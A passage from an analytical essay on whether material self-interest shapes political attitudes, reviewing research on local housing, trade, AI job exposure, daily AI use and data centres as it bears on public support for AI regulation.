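Most of these stakes came from state or national policy. In *Where Self-Interest Trumps Ideology* (2021), Marble and Nall argue that national policy is usually a poor place to look for self-interest, because its costs are spread thinly and people rarely blame it for their own fortunes. They studied local housing instead, where a new apartment block might lower the value of a family's main asset. They surveyed 4,100 people in the 20 largest American metropolitan areas, and classed respondents as liberal if they agreed that the federal government should ensure that all Americans have housing, and as conservative if they disagreed or were neutral. Liberal homeowners were the interesting group, because their principles favour more housing but their property gives them a reason to oppose it.

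In one experiment, Marble and Nall asked people how much they supported more apartment buildings in their area, on a scale from 1 to 5. Without any message, liberal homeowners averaged 3.05, conservative homeowners 2.69 and liberal renters 3.40. Other respondents first read that economists have shown that building more housing can reduce prices. Support among liberal homeowners who read this was 0.28 points lower, about a quarter of a standard deviation, and their average matched that of conservative homeowners. When the message added that lower prices can make communities more affordable for low- and middle-income families, liberal homeowners' support was the same as without any message. None of the messages affected support for detached houses with large yards, which threaten homeowners much less and were favoured by every group.

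The economists' sentence connected the building with the price of the respondent's house without changing what anyone stood to lose, and that was apparently enough to affect respondents' answers. This is good evidence that people need to see the link between a policy and their own situation before self-interest can affect their answer. However, it is one of two statistically significant results among twelve comparisons. In the other, conservative renters became less supportive of apartments after reading a version that added that prices aren't the only issue, even though cheaper housing would have benefited them.

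In the other experiment, each respondent judged one version of a plan for a 120-unit apartment building. The versions differed in how far away the building was and whether half the units would go to low-income tenants with housing vouchers. The table gives average support on the same scale. The ideology gap is the difference in support between liberal and conservative homeowners, and the ownership gap is the difference between liberal renters and liberal homeowners.

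| Version of the plan | Conservative owners | Liberal owners | Liberal renters | Ideology gap | Ownership gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No details | 2.61 | 2.89 | 3.68 | 0.28 | 0.79 |
| Market rents, quarter of a mile away | 2.38 | 2.77 | 3.46 | 0.39 | 0.69 |
| Market rents, two miles away | 2.97 | 2.94 | 3.29 | −0.03 | 0.35 |
| Half low-income, distance not given | 2.33 | 3.02 | 3.62 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
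| Half low-income, quarter of a mile away | 2.29 | 3.05 | 3.40 | 0.76 | 0.35 |
| Half low-income, two miles away | 2.41 | 3.16 | 3.79 | 0.75 | 0.63 |

Marble and Nall write that homeownership divided people more than ideology did in all their analyses. Their averages support that only for plans that did not mention low-income tenants. When a plan did mention them, homeowners differed more by ideology than liberals differed by homeownership. This is consistent with symbolic politics, since a phrase like "low-income housing voucher recipients" tends to evoke old feelings about the poor and government help. Distance also mattered less than one would expect if self-interest drove opinion. Moving the building from two miles away to a quarter of a mile lowered liberal homeowners' support by only 0.17 points at market rents and 0.11 with low-income tenants.

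Their policy questions produced similar results. Liberal homeowners were 22 points more likely than conservative ones to support rent control, but only 9 points more likely to support changing local laws to allow more construction. The gap between liberal homeowners and comparable liberal renters was 8 points on both policies. Ideology therefore mattered less for construction than for rent control, while self-interest mattered about the same for both.

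Homeowners also differ from renters in ways that have little to do with house prices, such as preferring quiet streets. Marble and Nall controlled for age, race, sex, income and population density, but they acknowledge that the comparison cannot prove that ownership causes the difference. They found no significant link between negative racial stereotypes and opposition to apartments, though they hadn't designed the survey to study race. Other survey work finds that liberals are ambivalent about new development even after controlling for ownership, and oppose it when reminded that it might require less environmental regulation. Self-interest clearly matters in housing, but "trumps" overstates its influence.

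### What the exceptions have in common

In all four cases, some people had much more at stake than others and could easily tell whether the policy would help or hurt them. The effect was also likely, came soon, and followed directly from the policy. A homeowner in 1978 could work out her saving from her last tax bill, and a man with draft lottery number 12 could expect to be called up in 1970. Housing fits this pattern least well, because a new building takes years and its effect on prices is uncertain. That may be why homeowners' answers depended so much on the question's wording.

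Chong, Citrin and Conley tested the importance of clear stakes more directly, in a telephone survey of a random sample of Americans about policies such as Social Security reform. People with a clear stake gave more self-interested answers, as did people the interviewer had prompted to think about their own situation. Those prompted to think about the country relied more on their values. A campaign or a news report could presumably prompt people in the same ways.

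Timing may also matter for psychological reasons. *Revisiting the self-interest versus values debate* starts from construal level theory, which holds that people think about near events concretely and distant ones abstractly. Because material interests are concrete and values are abstract, self-interest should influence attitudes more when a policy takes effect next month than when it takes effect in ten years.

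All this makes the list of conditions plausible, but researchers mostly drew it up after seeing where self-interest had mattered. Whenever a study finds no effect, a defender of self-interest can therefore reply that the stake wasn't clear enough. That reply fits busing poorly, because a parent's stake in it looks large, immediate and easy to understand, yet made almost no difference. Marble and Nall suggest that conservative parents had already made up their minds, so a personal stake added nothing. If so, self-interest is easiest to detect among people whose stakes conflict with their principles, or on issues where they have no settled view. Marble and Nall think local housing was such an issue partly because neither party had told its voters what to think about it.

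### Weeden and Kurzban's case that self-interest is common

In *The Hidden Agenda of the Political Mind*, the psychologists Jason Weeden and Robert Kurzban (2014) dispute that these cases are exceptions. They argue that most political views follow self-interest, usually without people noticing, and that researchers miss this because they look for the wrong interests. A person's sex life and family plans, for example, may predict her view of abortion much better than her income does. Weeden and Kurzban therefore widen self-interest beyond money to include sexual lifestyle, social status, and family and friends.

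They also say that self-interest matters under the narrow definition if the researcher matches the interest to the issue. In their clearest example, reported in their essay for ProSocial World, over half of unemployed people wanted more spending on unemployment benefits, compared with around a quarter of people in full-time work. They also checked claims that self-interest had no effect on views of affirmative action, health care and school funding, and concluded that most were false.

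The unemployment figures conflict less with the older studies than they seem to, because a standardised coefficient can be small when few people have a stake. If 50% of unemployed respondents and 25% of the others take a given position, and one respondent in twenty is unemployed, the coefficient for being unemployed is about .12. Weeden and Kurzban are right that a 25-point gap between two groups is large, but it explains little of the variation in the whole population, as Sears and his colleagues argue. The gap is more useful than the coefficient for forecasting how one threatened group will react to a policy.

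*The American Voter*, the classic study of elections in the 1950s, concluded that self-interest played a key role in people's views on social welfare. Weeden and Kurzban think the consensus later changed because researchers narrowed the definition of self-interest, treated group interest as something separate, and refused to interpret ordinary differences between rich and poor or old and young. Their objection is partly about terminology. A researcher who adopts their definition will find more self-interest in the same data but will not learn anything new about what would change people's minds.

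The economist Bryan Caplan objects in *Conspiracy Theory*, his review of the book, that Weeden and Kurzban ignore the size of the stakes. In his example, volunteers at a soup kitchen get one free lunch at McDonald's a year, and a determined believer in self-interest could say that they volunteer for the lunch. Similarly, when rich people who favour abortion rights vote Democratic, Weeden and Kurzban infer that their interest in abortion must outweigh their interest in low taxes, without measuring either. Caplan adds that it is often very hard to know how a policy will affect anyone. Educated people may favour a policy because they understand its effects better, rather than because it benefits them.

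In *Rejoinder to Weeden*, Caplan also proposed a test in which Weeden and Kurzban would add standard controls, such as ideology, to their models. If self-interest is as important as they say, the controls should have small coefficients, and the coefficients for self-interest should shrink by less than 25%. Adding the controls would guard against an obvious error, since unemployed people may have been more left-wing than average before they lost their jobs.

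But the test is too strict if material stakes can change ideology, as they did for men with low draft numbers. If losing a job made people 25 points more likely to want higher benefits, and 10 of those points arose because they became more liberal in general, a model that holds ideology constant would show an effect of only 15 points. The coefficient would shrink by 40% and fail Caplan's test, even though unemployment had caused the entire change. Controlling for ideology can therefore hide some of the effect of self-interest, and a single survey can't show whether that error is larger than the exaggeration that might result from leaving ideology out.

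According to Pacific Standard's *Tell Us What You Really Think*, Weeden and Kurzban consider theories that trace political opinions to personality circular. This is a fair criticism, similar to critics' complaint that measures of symbolic racism overlapped with the opinions they were meant to explain. In Penn Arts & Sciences Magazine's *Democracy May Be Less Deliberative Than You Think*, Kurzban concedes that self-interest may not matter "in domains distant from everyday concerns". Sears could agree, and the two sides would then disagree mainly about how many issues are distant.

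### Opinions and purchases

Reny and Sears studied the Affordable Care Act of 2010, or Obamacare, which offered subsidised insurance to people who had none. In 2020 they found a split between opinions about health insurance and decisions to buy it, which suggests that the same person can follow her symbolic predispositions in one decision and her material stakes in another.

The difference makes sense even for someone who weighs her interests carefully. A woman without insurance who tells a pollster that she dislikes Obamacare loses nothing, because her answer will not decide whether the law survives. If she refuses to buy a subsidised plan and then breaks her leg, she pays the hospital herself. The result therefore shows only that people have little reason to follow their interests when they state an opinion, not that they are unable to see them. What people do about a threat is also poor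 evidence of why they hold a policy attitude. A bookkeeper who enrols in a nursing course because of AI takes the threat to her job seriously, but her support for regulating AI might still come from her dislike of billionaires.

### A checklist for AI

A claim that material stakes explain someone's view of AI regulation is more credible the more of these questions have the answer yes.

1. Is the stake large enough to notice in the household's income, bills, home or health? The cigarette tax suggests that a small cost can be enough if people pay it every day.
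2. Does the person know about it? The nurse with AI shares in her pension does not.
3. Does she think the gain or loss is likely? A researcher's estimate that software could do her job is not the same as her own expectation that it will.
4. Will it come within a few years? The mother of the seven-year-old fails here, however sincere her fear.
5. Would the proposed rule itself change what she gains or loses? Mandatory safety testing might prevent a disaster and still do nothing to save a bookkeeper's job, so a survey that asks only about testing could miss her self-interest entirely.
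6. Do her stakes point away from her party and ideology, or does she have no settled loyalty on the issue? If everything points the same way, her answer will look the same whichever motive produced it.

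## Personal stakes in AI through jobs, daily use and data centres

AI can affect a household through someone's job, a tool they use every day, or a data centre planned nearby. These stakes meet the conditions for self-interest to very different degrees. A resident can hear a data centre's cooling fans, but a bookkeeper may lose her job to software in three years or not at all.

### Measuring exposure at work

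Researchers studying whether a threatened job changes people's politics must first decide whose jobs are threatened. Most use occupational exposure, the share of an occupation's tasks that AI can do or speed up. The best-known measure comes from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), in which human raters and GPT-4 judged task descriptions from O*NET, an American database of occupations. A task is directly exposed if a model like GPT-4 would at least halve the time it takes, with no loss of quality. Some other tasks meet this threshold only with extra software built around the model.

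Bloom and Makridis (2026), in *The Politics of AI*, give the formula that turns these ratings into a score for an occupation:

β = E1 + 0.5 × E2

E1 is the share of tasks directly exposed, and E2 is the share exposed only with the extra software. Suppose a bookkeeper has 20 tasks. A language model alone could halve the time for 8 of them, and software built on the model could do the same for another 6. Then E1 is 0.4, E2 is 0.3, and her occupation scores 0.4 plus half of 0.3, or 0.55.

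According to the human ratings, only 3% of American workers had more than half their tasks exposed to the language model alone, but the share rose to as much as 49% when complementary software and other generative models were included. The lower figure is out of date because the raters were judging a 2023 model and current models can do far more. The ranking of occupations is probably less out of date than the percentages.

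The bigger problem for political research is that the score measures time saved, which could be good or bad for the worker. With a score of 0.55, the bookkeeper might finish the accounts sooner and take on more clients, or her employer might dismiss half the bookkeepers. In *From Aspiration to Disillusion?*, Inglese (2025) expects AI to create winners and losers within the same skill group, mostly among people with post-secondary education. Two accountants with the same degree and the same exposure score could therefore have opposite material stakes.

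Exposure is also only a rough guide to who uses AI. Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026), in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, surveyed 25,146 American workers in six waves between December 2024 and March 2026. Workers in exposed occupations used AI more, but managers used it more than their exposure scores implied, and office and administrative workers used it less. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do*, found that occupations with low predicted exposure but high use tend to give workers a lot of autonomy. A manager can start using a chatbot without the permission a clerk may need.

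Bick and colleagues also compared their survey data on the tasks people use AI for with three measures based on chat logs from Claude, ChatGPT and Copilot. The correlation between any two of the four measures was below 0.4. Much of the disagreement seems to arise because the software that sorts chats into tasks usually has no information about the user's occupation. For example, a request to shorten a document might come from a lawyer or a nurse.

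Errors like these make self-interest look weaker than it is. Bick and colleagues report correlations between tasks, not people, but suppose a measure of people's stakes in AI had a reliability of 0.4. A true correlation of .30 between stakes and support for regulation would then appear as .30 × √0.4, or about .19, even if the survey measured support perfectly.

### Who expects to gain and who expects to lose

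Workers' own expectations about AI are closer to a motive than a researcher's score of their job's exposure to it. *Linking artificial intelligence job exposure to expectations* (Green, Grant and colleagues, 2025) reports that in a representative British survey, 10% of workers expected to be winners from AI at work, 24% expected to be losers, and about two thirds expected to be neither. These expectations correlated with occupational exposure but also varied with education, gender, age and sector.

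The winners and losers supported redistribution to a similar degree but differed over immigration and over investment in education and training. Exposure scores could not explain these patterns. A study that relied on the scores alone would have put hopeful and frightened workers in the same category and missed their disagreement.

YouGov surveyed more than 11,000 adults in eight European countries for a study led by the political scientist Florian Stoeckel. According to the University of Exeter's *Consistent social divides across Europe about perceptions of AI and job security*, about a third saw generative AI as an opportunity for their jobs, a third as a threat and a third as both. Those thirds add up to the whole sample, with no share left for people who expect no effect, the largest group in the British survey. The European figure for people who feel threatened is therefore probably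 too high.

Hartley and colleagues asked American workers how likely they were to lose their job to generative AI within two years, and the average answer was 20%. Workers in more exposed occupations gave an average of 21%, against 16% in less exposed ones, so exposure goes with a slightly higher perceived risk. Individual estimates varied widely. Of the workers who didn't use AI in their jobs, 53% put the risk below 5%, compared with 40% of those who did. Of those who used AI, 10% put the risk above 50%.

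These probabilities look too high. In a 2024 survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, workers put their chance of losing their job for any reason within a year at 13% on average. If that risk stayed constant, it would be about 24% over two years, and AI alone would account for most of it if these probabilities were right. People may overestimate a danger when asked about it alone. Hartley and colleagues found no statistically significant change in job postings or layoffs in exposed occupations. But *The Politics of AI* cites payroll research that found employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations fell relative to other workers, so some young people may have better grounds for their fear.

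Polls give different upper limits on how much of the majority for AI regulation could come from people afraid for their own jobs. In the Gallup data that Bloom and Makridis used, about 12% of workers thought that technology or AI was somewhat or very likely to eliminate their job within five years. Even if everyone in the country had a job and all those who feared losing it wanted more regulation, they would make up less than a fifth of the 66% who wanted it in Navigator's October poll. In the Noble Predictive Insights poll, about 40% were worried about their own job and 64% favoured regulation, so worried workers could be up to three fifths of the supporters. Which limit is better depends on whether a vague worry is enough to motivate someone, and we can't tell that from either poll.

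Worry about other people's jobs is even more common, but such sociotropic worry is poor evidence of self-interest. Common Dreams' *Fearing Mass Job Loss, Working-Class US Voters Believe Government Must Act* reported a poll of just over 2,500 working-class voters for Working Families Power, an advocacy group, in which 73% worried that AI would cause job losses in the United States. *Fear outweighs optimism as Britons brace for AI-driven job disruption* (Horton, 2026) reported King's College London research in which more than two thirds of British workers worried about the economic impact of job losses from AI.

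### Exposed workers and redistribution

Lall (2026), in *The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence*, found that people in Western Europe whose occupations were more exposed to AI were less supportive of redistribution, the left and the populist right, and more supportive of the mainstream right. He argues that exposed workers tend to expect AI to raise their productivity, and so their earnings, without a matching rise in the risk of losing their job. That expectation gives them less reason to vote for higher taxes. If they mainly feared for their incomes, they should want the government to tax and spend more, as insurance.

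Exposed occupations are also better paid on average, and well-paid people have reason to oppose redistribution with or without AI. Lall also used original experimental data, which makes his case stronger than the observed associations alone would.

*How does AI automation impact workers' political behaviour?* used European Social Survey data from 26 countries and found that AI exposure was associated with more support for radical right parties. This conflicts with Lall's finding on the populist right, since the two labels cover many of the same parties. The two studies measure exposure differently, with this one using the overlap between patents and occupational tasks, but the timing of its interviews matters more. They came from waves 8 to 10 of the survey, which ended before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Few respondents could have been thinking about a chatbot taking their job,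 so the link may reflect older technologies or other features of the occupations.

Neither study establishes what exposed workers think about regulating AI. The court translator who wants courts to use human translators may not want higher taxes, because he wants to keep earning a living from translation. An office worker who expects AI to get her promoted might oppose both the taxes and the rules.

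### What happens when people learn of a threat

A survey experiment avoids some of these problems by randomly assigning who reads about the threat. Heinrich and Witko (2025), in *Self-interest and preferences for the regulation of artificial intelligence*, gave some people news about technology's effects on routine, repetitive work and others news about its effects on white-collar, cognitive work. A placebo group read neither. The researchers expected both kinds of news to increase support for regulation, especially when the news concerned a person's own type of job.

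This design helps separate self-interest from sociotropic concern. If a bookkeeper wants more regulation after reading about warehouse work, she is presumably reacting to other people's losses. If reading about office work increases her support more, the difference suggests self-interest, although loyalty to other office workers could have the same effect.

On average, people responded modestly, but those who knew more about technology responded strongly and in the way the researchers expected. This makes sense if people need to be aware of their stake in AI before self-interest affects their views. But the researchers randomly assigned the news items, not people's knowledge of technology. Knowledgeable people may also be better educated, follow politics more closely or read the news items more carefully, and any of these could explain their stronger response.

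A more personal approach is to tell workers about their own tasks. *What if you see it?*, FBK-IRVAPP's announcement of a seminar by Massimo Anelli of Bocconi University, describes a survey experiment with workers in 176 occupations and three countries. The researchers told them how well language models could do the most frequent tasks in their field, and studied whether they saw the technology as an opportunity or a threat and which policies they preferred. Earlier research found that workers displaced by routine automation often didn't know what had put their jobs at risk. Some withdrew from politics, while others demanded redistribution or turned against immigration and trade. A translator who learns that a model can translate a contract is less likely to blame immigrants.

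The announcement also suggests why workers threatened by language models might want something other than redistribution. Many have spent years acquiring specialised skills and have a strong incentive to protect the value of those skills. Unemployment benefit would replace part of a translator's income for a while but would not preserve the value of her training, which a limit on the use of AI in her field might do.

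In other research on automation, the economists Golin and Rauh told workers how likely people in their occupation were to lose their jobs. This changed how much taxation and how many handouts the workers wanted, mainly among those who had underestimated the risk. They also became more likely to say they would join a union to seek job protection, but their plans to retrain or switch occupations did not change.

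That is the reverse of the pattern for health insurance, where self-interest was evident in what people bought but hardly at all in their opinions. One possible reason is that retraining can take years and may fail, while a subsidised insurance plan is easy to buy. So a threat may affect people's politics even if they do not act on it.

Telling people that AI will arrive sooner seems to have less effect. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* describes an experiment by the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang with 2,440 American adults. The researchers gave respondents forecasts for the arrival of "transformative AI" ranging from 2026 to 2060. Respondents who read earlier dates were slightly more anxious about losing their jobs to automation, but no more supportive of retraining or a universal basic income.

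This result is only weak evidence against the idea that self-interest matters more when the stake is close, because the forecasts did not meaningfully change people's expectations of when job losses would happen. Someone who reads that transformative AI is coming next year but still expects to keep her job for twenty years has no closer stake than before. The experiment shows that a forecast is a weak way to change people's expectations, but it shows little about what they would want if they really expected to lose their jobs soon. Retraining and basic income are also forms of help for workers, not rules for AI companies.

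Threatened workers might also turn to the government more in some countries than in others. In *New Technology, New Employment Threat?*, Grant, Green and Evans compare support for AI regulation in the United States and in Britain, which has a stronger tradition of government intervention in the economy. They also weigh exposure at work against concern about the national economy and democracy. If a British and an American clerk faced the same threat from the same software and only the British clerk responded by wanting regulation, her attitude would have to depend partly on ideas about the role of government, not on the threat alone.

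### Why party and exposure overlap

Outside experiments, a link between exposure and political attitudes might reflect the kind of people who hold exposed jobs. Bloom and Makridis studied 17,369 American workers in Gallup's workforce panel in 2024 and 2025. Democrats' occupations were about 0.18 standard deviations more exposed than Republicans'. At the end of 2025, 27.8% of Democrats used AI at least a few times a week, compared with 22.5% of Republicans.

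Education explains much of the party gap in frequent use. In the sample, 57% of Democrats had a college degree, compared with 30% of Republicans. The table shows how the gap changes when Bloom and Makridis hold different characteristics constant.

| Held constant, besides the date of the survey | Democrats' lead in frequent AI use (percentage points) |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing else | 4.8 |
| Age and basic demographics | 4.1 |
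| Education | 0.8 |
| Broad occupation | 1.6 |
| Industry | 2.3 |
| All of these | −2.1 |

The gap in AI use between Democrats and Republicans is no longer statistically significant when education alone is held constant. Among otherwise similar workers in similar jobs, Democrats use AI slightly less than Republicans do. The partisan gap in exposure shrinks to 0.007 standard deviations among workers in the same industry with similar education and experience.

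This makes a simple correlation between exposure and support for AI regulation hard to interpret. Suppose a survey finds that accountants support regulation more than roofers do. The accountants may fear for their jobs, or they may just be more likely to be Democrats. Controlling for party helps, but college can influence people's jobs, their party and their view of technology companies, so researchers should also control for education. Controlling for detailed occupation, however, would remove the exposure they want to study.

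Differences in fear of job loss can explain very little of Democrats' greater support for regulation. In the same data, 14.1% of Democrats and 13.1% of Republicans thought their job was likely to disappear within five years, a difference that was not statistically significant. Navigator found a 13-point gap between the parties in support for more regulation. Even if fear for one's job turned every opponent of regulation into a supporter, the one-point difference in fear would account for only one point of that gap.

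The Gallup data cover only workers aged 25 to 65. Bloom and Makridis assigned independents to the party they had last named and dropped people who had only ever called themselves independent, so the sample lacks many of the people with the weakest party loyalties, for whom personal stakes might matter most. This omission affects how well the study describes the public more than how well it compares Democrats and Republicans.

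AI can also change an area's politics by bringing in new voters. *The Electoral Consequences of AI Adoption* (Antoniades, Balcazar and colleagues, 2025) estimates how demand for AI workers affected American counties' votes in the 2020 and 2024 presidential elections. The estimate relies on the unexpected success of ChatGPT, which affected some local labour markets more than others. A rise of one standard deviation in the AI share of job vacancies, about a tenth of a percentage point, increased the Democratic vote share by 3.4 points.

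They attribute this partly to moderate voters who rewarded the party in the White House for a better local economy, and partly to educated, left-leaning workers who moved in. Only the first explanation involves voters changing their minds because of a material stake, since new arrivals can make a county more Democratic without anyone changing loyalties.

An effect of 3.4 points is surprisingly large for such a small change in vacancies. The researchers controlled for robots, import competition, Covid-19 and other local conditions, but AI vacancies may still partly reflect wider prosperity. The Democrats also held the presidency in 2024, so the result could reflect support for incumbents more than for the left. Either way, the first noticeable effect of AI on many voters' interests may have been positive.

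### People who use AI every day

Most people who told Navigator that they love AI still wanted more regulation of it, even though people who rely on AI seem to have a reason to oppose restrictions. Whether this is evidence against self-interest as an explanation of their views depends on how much they would lose from the rules. Mandatory safety testing might delay a new model by a few months, while users kept the current one. If a company passed on its costs by raising a $20 monthly subscription by a tenth, a user would pay $24 more a year. California's 1988 cigarette tax cost a pack-a-day smoker nearly four times as much, and smokers also faced growing pressure to quit.

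Heavy users should object more than occasional users to a rule that charges them for each use. Common Dreams reported that Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Greg Casar had proposed a tax on the use of AI to pay for jobs programmes for affected workers. If heavy users opposed such a tax much more than occasional users, but the two groups supported safety testing equally, self-interest would be a good explanation. A general question about "more regulation" can't show this, because respondents imagine different rules.

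Most workers also have little to lose as users. In the Gallup data for 2024 and 2025, 55% of Democrats and 65% of Republicans used AI at work once a year at most. Hartley and colleagues put use at work in the mid-to-high 30% range in late 2025, with the typical user spending five hours a week using AI. Restrictions would inconvenience that user, but probably less than losing email would. These surveys cover only use at work, so they miss students and people who use chatbots as companions, some of whom may be much more attached to AI.

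Heavy users may also have a reason to want rules. Hartley and colleagues found that people's perceived chance of losing their job was 3.2 points higher for each additional ten hours a week they used AI, even among demographically similar workers in the same broad occupation. People with above-average fear were more likely to use AI for programming, mathematics or technology design, while the less fearful used it more for writing. The researchers suggest that people learn what AI can replace by watching it do central parts of their work. Programmers may therefore have the most reason to fear AI, even though they would also miss it most.

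This finding is a correlation, and fear could lead to more use. A worker who already fears losing her job might practise with AI for longer in the hope of keeping it. In an online experiment with 1,041 British adults (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia 2024), trying generative AI did not make people feel more at risk and improved their opinion of it, which gives some reason to doubt that use creates fear. But a short online session is very different from a year of seeing AI take over the most skilled part of one's job.

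A daily user's stake in regulation is therefore usually small, and it often gives them reasons both to support and to oppose it. The science teacher in Utah who prepares her lessons with AI and wants AI companies reined in is not acting against any obvious interest, since she could probably still prepare lessons that way under most of the rules pollsters ask about.

### Data centres

Self-interest ought to show most clearly in attitudes toward data centres, because a project has a known location, its effects may start within a few years, and blocking it would prevent them. But its harms reach different people. Only those who live fairly close will hear the noise, while pressure on water affects anyone who shares the supply. Higher electricity costs can fall on all of a utility's customers, including people a hundred miles away. Measuring only the distance from a respondent's home to the nearest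 data centre will therefore capture exposure to noise but miss much of the effect on electricity bills.

A rise in electricity bills is also harder to trace to its source than a cigarette tax. If a household pays $150 a month for electricity, a 10% rise costs it $180 a year, about twice what the tax cost a pack-a-day smoker. But the bill won't normally show how much of the rise comes from data centres. The customer might blame the utility, the price of gas or the governor until she hears another explanation from a campaigner or a news report. Some residents also stand to gain, such as an electrician who gets work on the site or a parent whose school district collects more tax.

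Gallup found in May 2026 that seven in ten Americans opposed data centres near their communities. Far fewer can live beside a data centre or a planned one, so most of those opposed were imagining the stake. The question was also worded so that everyone would picture a data centre nearby, whether they lived in an empty county or across the road from a building site. This hides the difference in opinion that would reveal self-interest. A better test would compare people near real projects with similar people elsewhere, preferably before and after a company announces its plans.

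Democrats in the Reuters/Ipsos poll were 26 points more likely than Republicans to support limits on building data centres. Where people live cannot explain a gap that large. If living near a project made someone 30 points more likely to support limits, the share of Democrats living near one would have to be 87 points higher than the share of Republicans to produce the whole gap. Views about government, business and the environment are a more likely source. But party doesn't explain why more than four in ten Republicans also want limits, and local costs might be part of the reason.

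Dislike of technology companies is harder to separate from either. A resident who says that a billionaire's data centre will drive up her bill is giving a material and a symbolic reason at once. If she would accept a factory that used as much electricity and water and made as much noise, her objection must be partly about AI or its owners. If she would oppose the factory just as strongly, the costs are probably enough to explain her objection. Distance from the data centre may also matter less than expected, as it did for liberal homeowners in the housing study.

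Opposing a local data centre is also different from supporting AI safety regulation. A resident worried about noise would be satisfied if the company built in the next county, but that would not make AI safer. Mandatory testing of AI models would not address concerns about her water or utility bills. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, at least 18% of Republicans and 11% of Democrats must have wanted stricter AI regulation without supporting limits on data centres.

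One policy can still serve both demands. A national halt to construction, unlike a local ban, might slow the development of advanced AI. Common Dreams reported that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had introduced a bill to stop the building of AI data centres nationwide until there were strong national safeguards for workers, consumers, communities, privacy, civil rights and the environment. People could support it because they worry about their electricity bills or their jobs, or because they distrust the companies. That coalition is broad, but a company could win over those worried about electricity bills by paying for its own power supply, without accepting any new rules for its AI.

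## Concern for the country and perceived danger

More Americans expect AI to harm society than to harm them personally. Good Faith Media's *U.S. Adults Have Mixed Views of AI, Pew Study Finds* (2026) reports a Pew survey in which 40% expected AI to have a negative effect on society and 16% a positive one. For their own lives, 31% expected a negative effect and 23% a positive one. At least 9% of the sample therefore expected a negative effect on society but not on themselves. If those people want regulation, self-interest is an unlikely reason.

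People who support AI regulation might be worried about the country as a whole (sociotropic concern), or they might think AI is dangerous to people in general. Neither motive fits the old contrast between symbolic politics and self-interest.

### Trade as the model case

Suppose a steelworker in Ohio opposes free trade. If his reason is that his own mill may close, he acts from self-interest, and guaranteeing his job should change his mind. If his job is safe but he worries about steelworkers elsewhere, he acts from group interest, which Bobo accused Sears of leaving out, and a recovery of the steel industry should change his mind. If he thinks imports are making the United States poorer, his concern is sociotropic, and better news about the whole economy should change his mind.

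Economists had two theories about who would oppose trade out of self-interest. One predicted opposition from less skilled workers in rich countries, since trade tends to hurt them and help highly skilled workers. The other predicted it from people whose industries competed with imports. In *Support for Free Trade* (2009), the political scientists Edward Mansfield and Diana Mutz tested both theories on two national surveys of Americans and found little support for either. People's views depended less on their own stakes in trade than on how they thought it affected the American economy.

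Educated people were more favourable to trade, which looked like an exception because the skills theory predicts it. But Mansfield and Mutz found that education mattered less as a sign of people's skills than of their anxiety about foreigners and other out-groups. So even attitudes toward trade, the model case of sociotropic concern, reflect a good deal of symbolic politics.

A gloomy view of the national economy also does not prove that someone's motive is unselfish. A worker whose plant has closed may conclude from his own loss that trade is ruining the country. Beliefs about trade's effects also overlap with preferences about trade policy, a problem that the symbolic racism scales shared. Someone who says that trade hurts the economy has more or less said that she wants less of it.

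Researchers can also overlook self-interest because workers displaced by machines sometimes blame trade or immigration. *Misattributed blame* reports that, in the 2016 American National Election Studies, workers at higher risk of automation were more likely to oppose free trade agreements and favour immigration restrictions, even after controls for the standard explanations. Researchers who checked only whether imports threatened a worker's industry would have missed this link.

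### Using AI and wanting help for others

Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024), in *Rage Against the Machine*, argue that AI produces sociotropic concern too. In July 2023 they gave 1,041 British adults, all with ChatGPT accounts, three office tasks: improving an email about a workplace dispute, judging how persuasive two opposing texts were, and answering questions about a difficult text. They encouraged about half the respondents, chosen at random, to use ChatGPT and told the rest to work without it.

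Trying ChatGPT made people more supportive of government help for workers. The effect was clear for training but only marginally significant for unemployment benefits and guaranteed jobs. People who tried it also placed themselves further to the left. Since they did not feel more at risk themselves, on average, Haslberger and colleagues conclude that they were thinking of other people.

The experiment supports that conclusion only weakly. The researchers had predicted that using AI would make people fear for their own jobs, and they did not preregister the sociotropic explanation. They also didn't ask how worried respondents were about others. The closest thing to a direct measure is an open question about dealing with AI's effects on the labour market. In response, the ChatGPT group wrote slightly less than the others about job losses and help for those affected, and slightly more about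 what AI can't do.

The average also does not show that parts of the sample moved in opposite directions. One question was whether respondents were likely to lose their jobs because they were not good enough with technology or because someone with better skills would replace them.

| Group | Likely to lose job: without ChatGPT | Likely to lose job: with ChatGPT | Effect of ChatGPT on support for government help |
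| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Men | 8% | 10% | Up for unemployment benefits and training |
| Women | 13% | 7% | Down for unemployment benefits, unchanged for training |
| No degree | 6% | 14% | Up |
| Degree | 11% | 8% | Clearly up only for training |

Support for benefits rose among the people who became more afraid and fell among women, who became less afraid. This is roughly what self-interest predicts. The groups are small and some of the changes could be due to chance, so the table doesn't establish that self-interest caused them, but it does remove much of the reason for ruling self-interest out. Support for training is ambiguous, because someone who has just found ChatGPT useful might want a course for herself.

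People in the ChatGPT group were 7 to 10 points less likely to call AI a serious threat to humanity or to want the government to limit some forms of it. Even if using AI does make people worry about others, they may want the government to retrain those who lose out rather than regulate the companies.

### Beliefs about who wins and who loses

For *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, Sophie Borwein, Beatrice Magistro and colleagues (2026) surveyed 6,056 Americans and Canadians about who would gain and lose from AI. They asked whether AI would replace workers or make them more useful, and whether it would raise or lower wages, prices and hiring. They then used latent class analysis, which sorts people into groups with similar patterns of answers.

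*Mapping the Mindsets* (Magistro 2026) identifies four groups, called Complementers, Substituters, Skeptics and Uncertains. Complementers think AI enhances what workers can do, and Substituters think it replaces them. The paper describes the Skeptics as highly doubtful of AI's promised effects, but *Tracking Americans’ Causal Beliefs about A.I. in the Workplace*, the Russell Sage Foundation's summary of Magistro's next project, describes them as lacking decisive views. If the summary is right, some Skeptics may have answered without holding a real opinion (non-attitudes).

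Substituters were more likely to support taxes on automation, heavy regulation of AI and restrictions on immigration. Complementers preferred policies that help workers adapt, such as retraining and wage insurance, which replaces part of the lost pay when someone has to take a lower-paying job.

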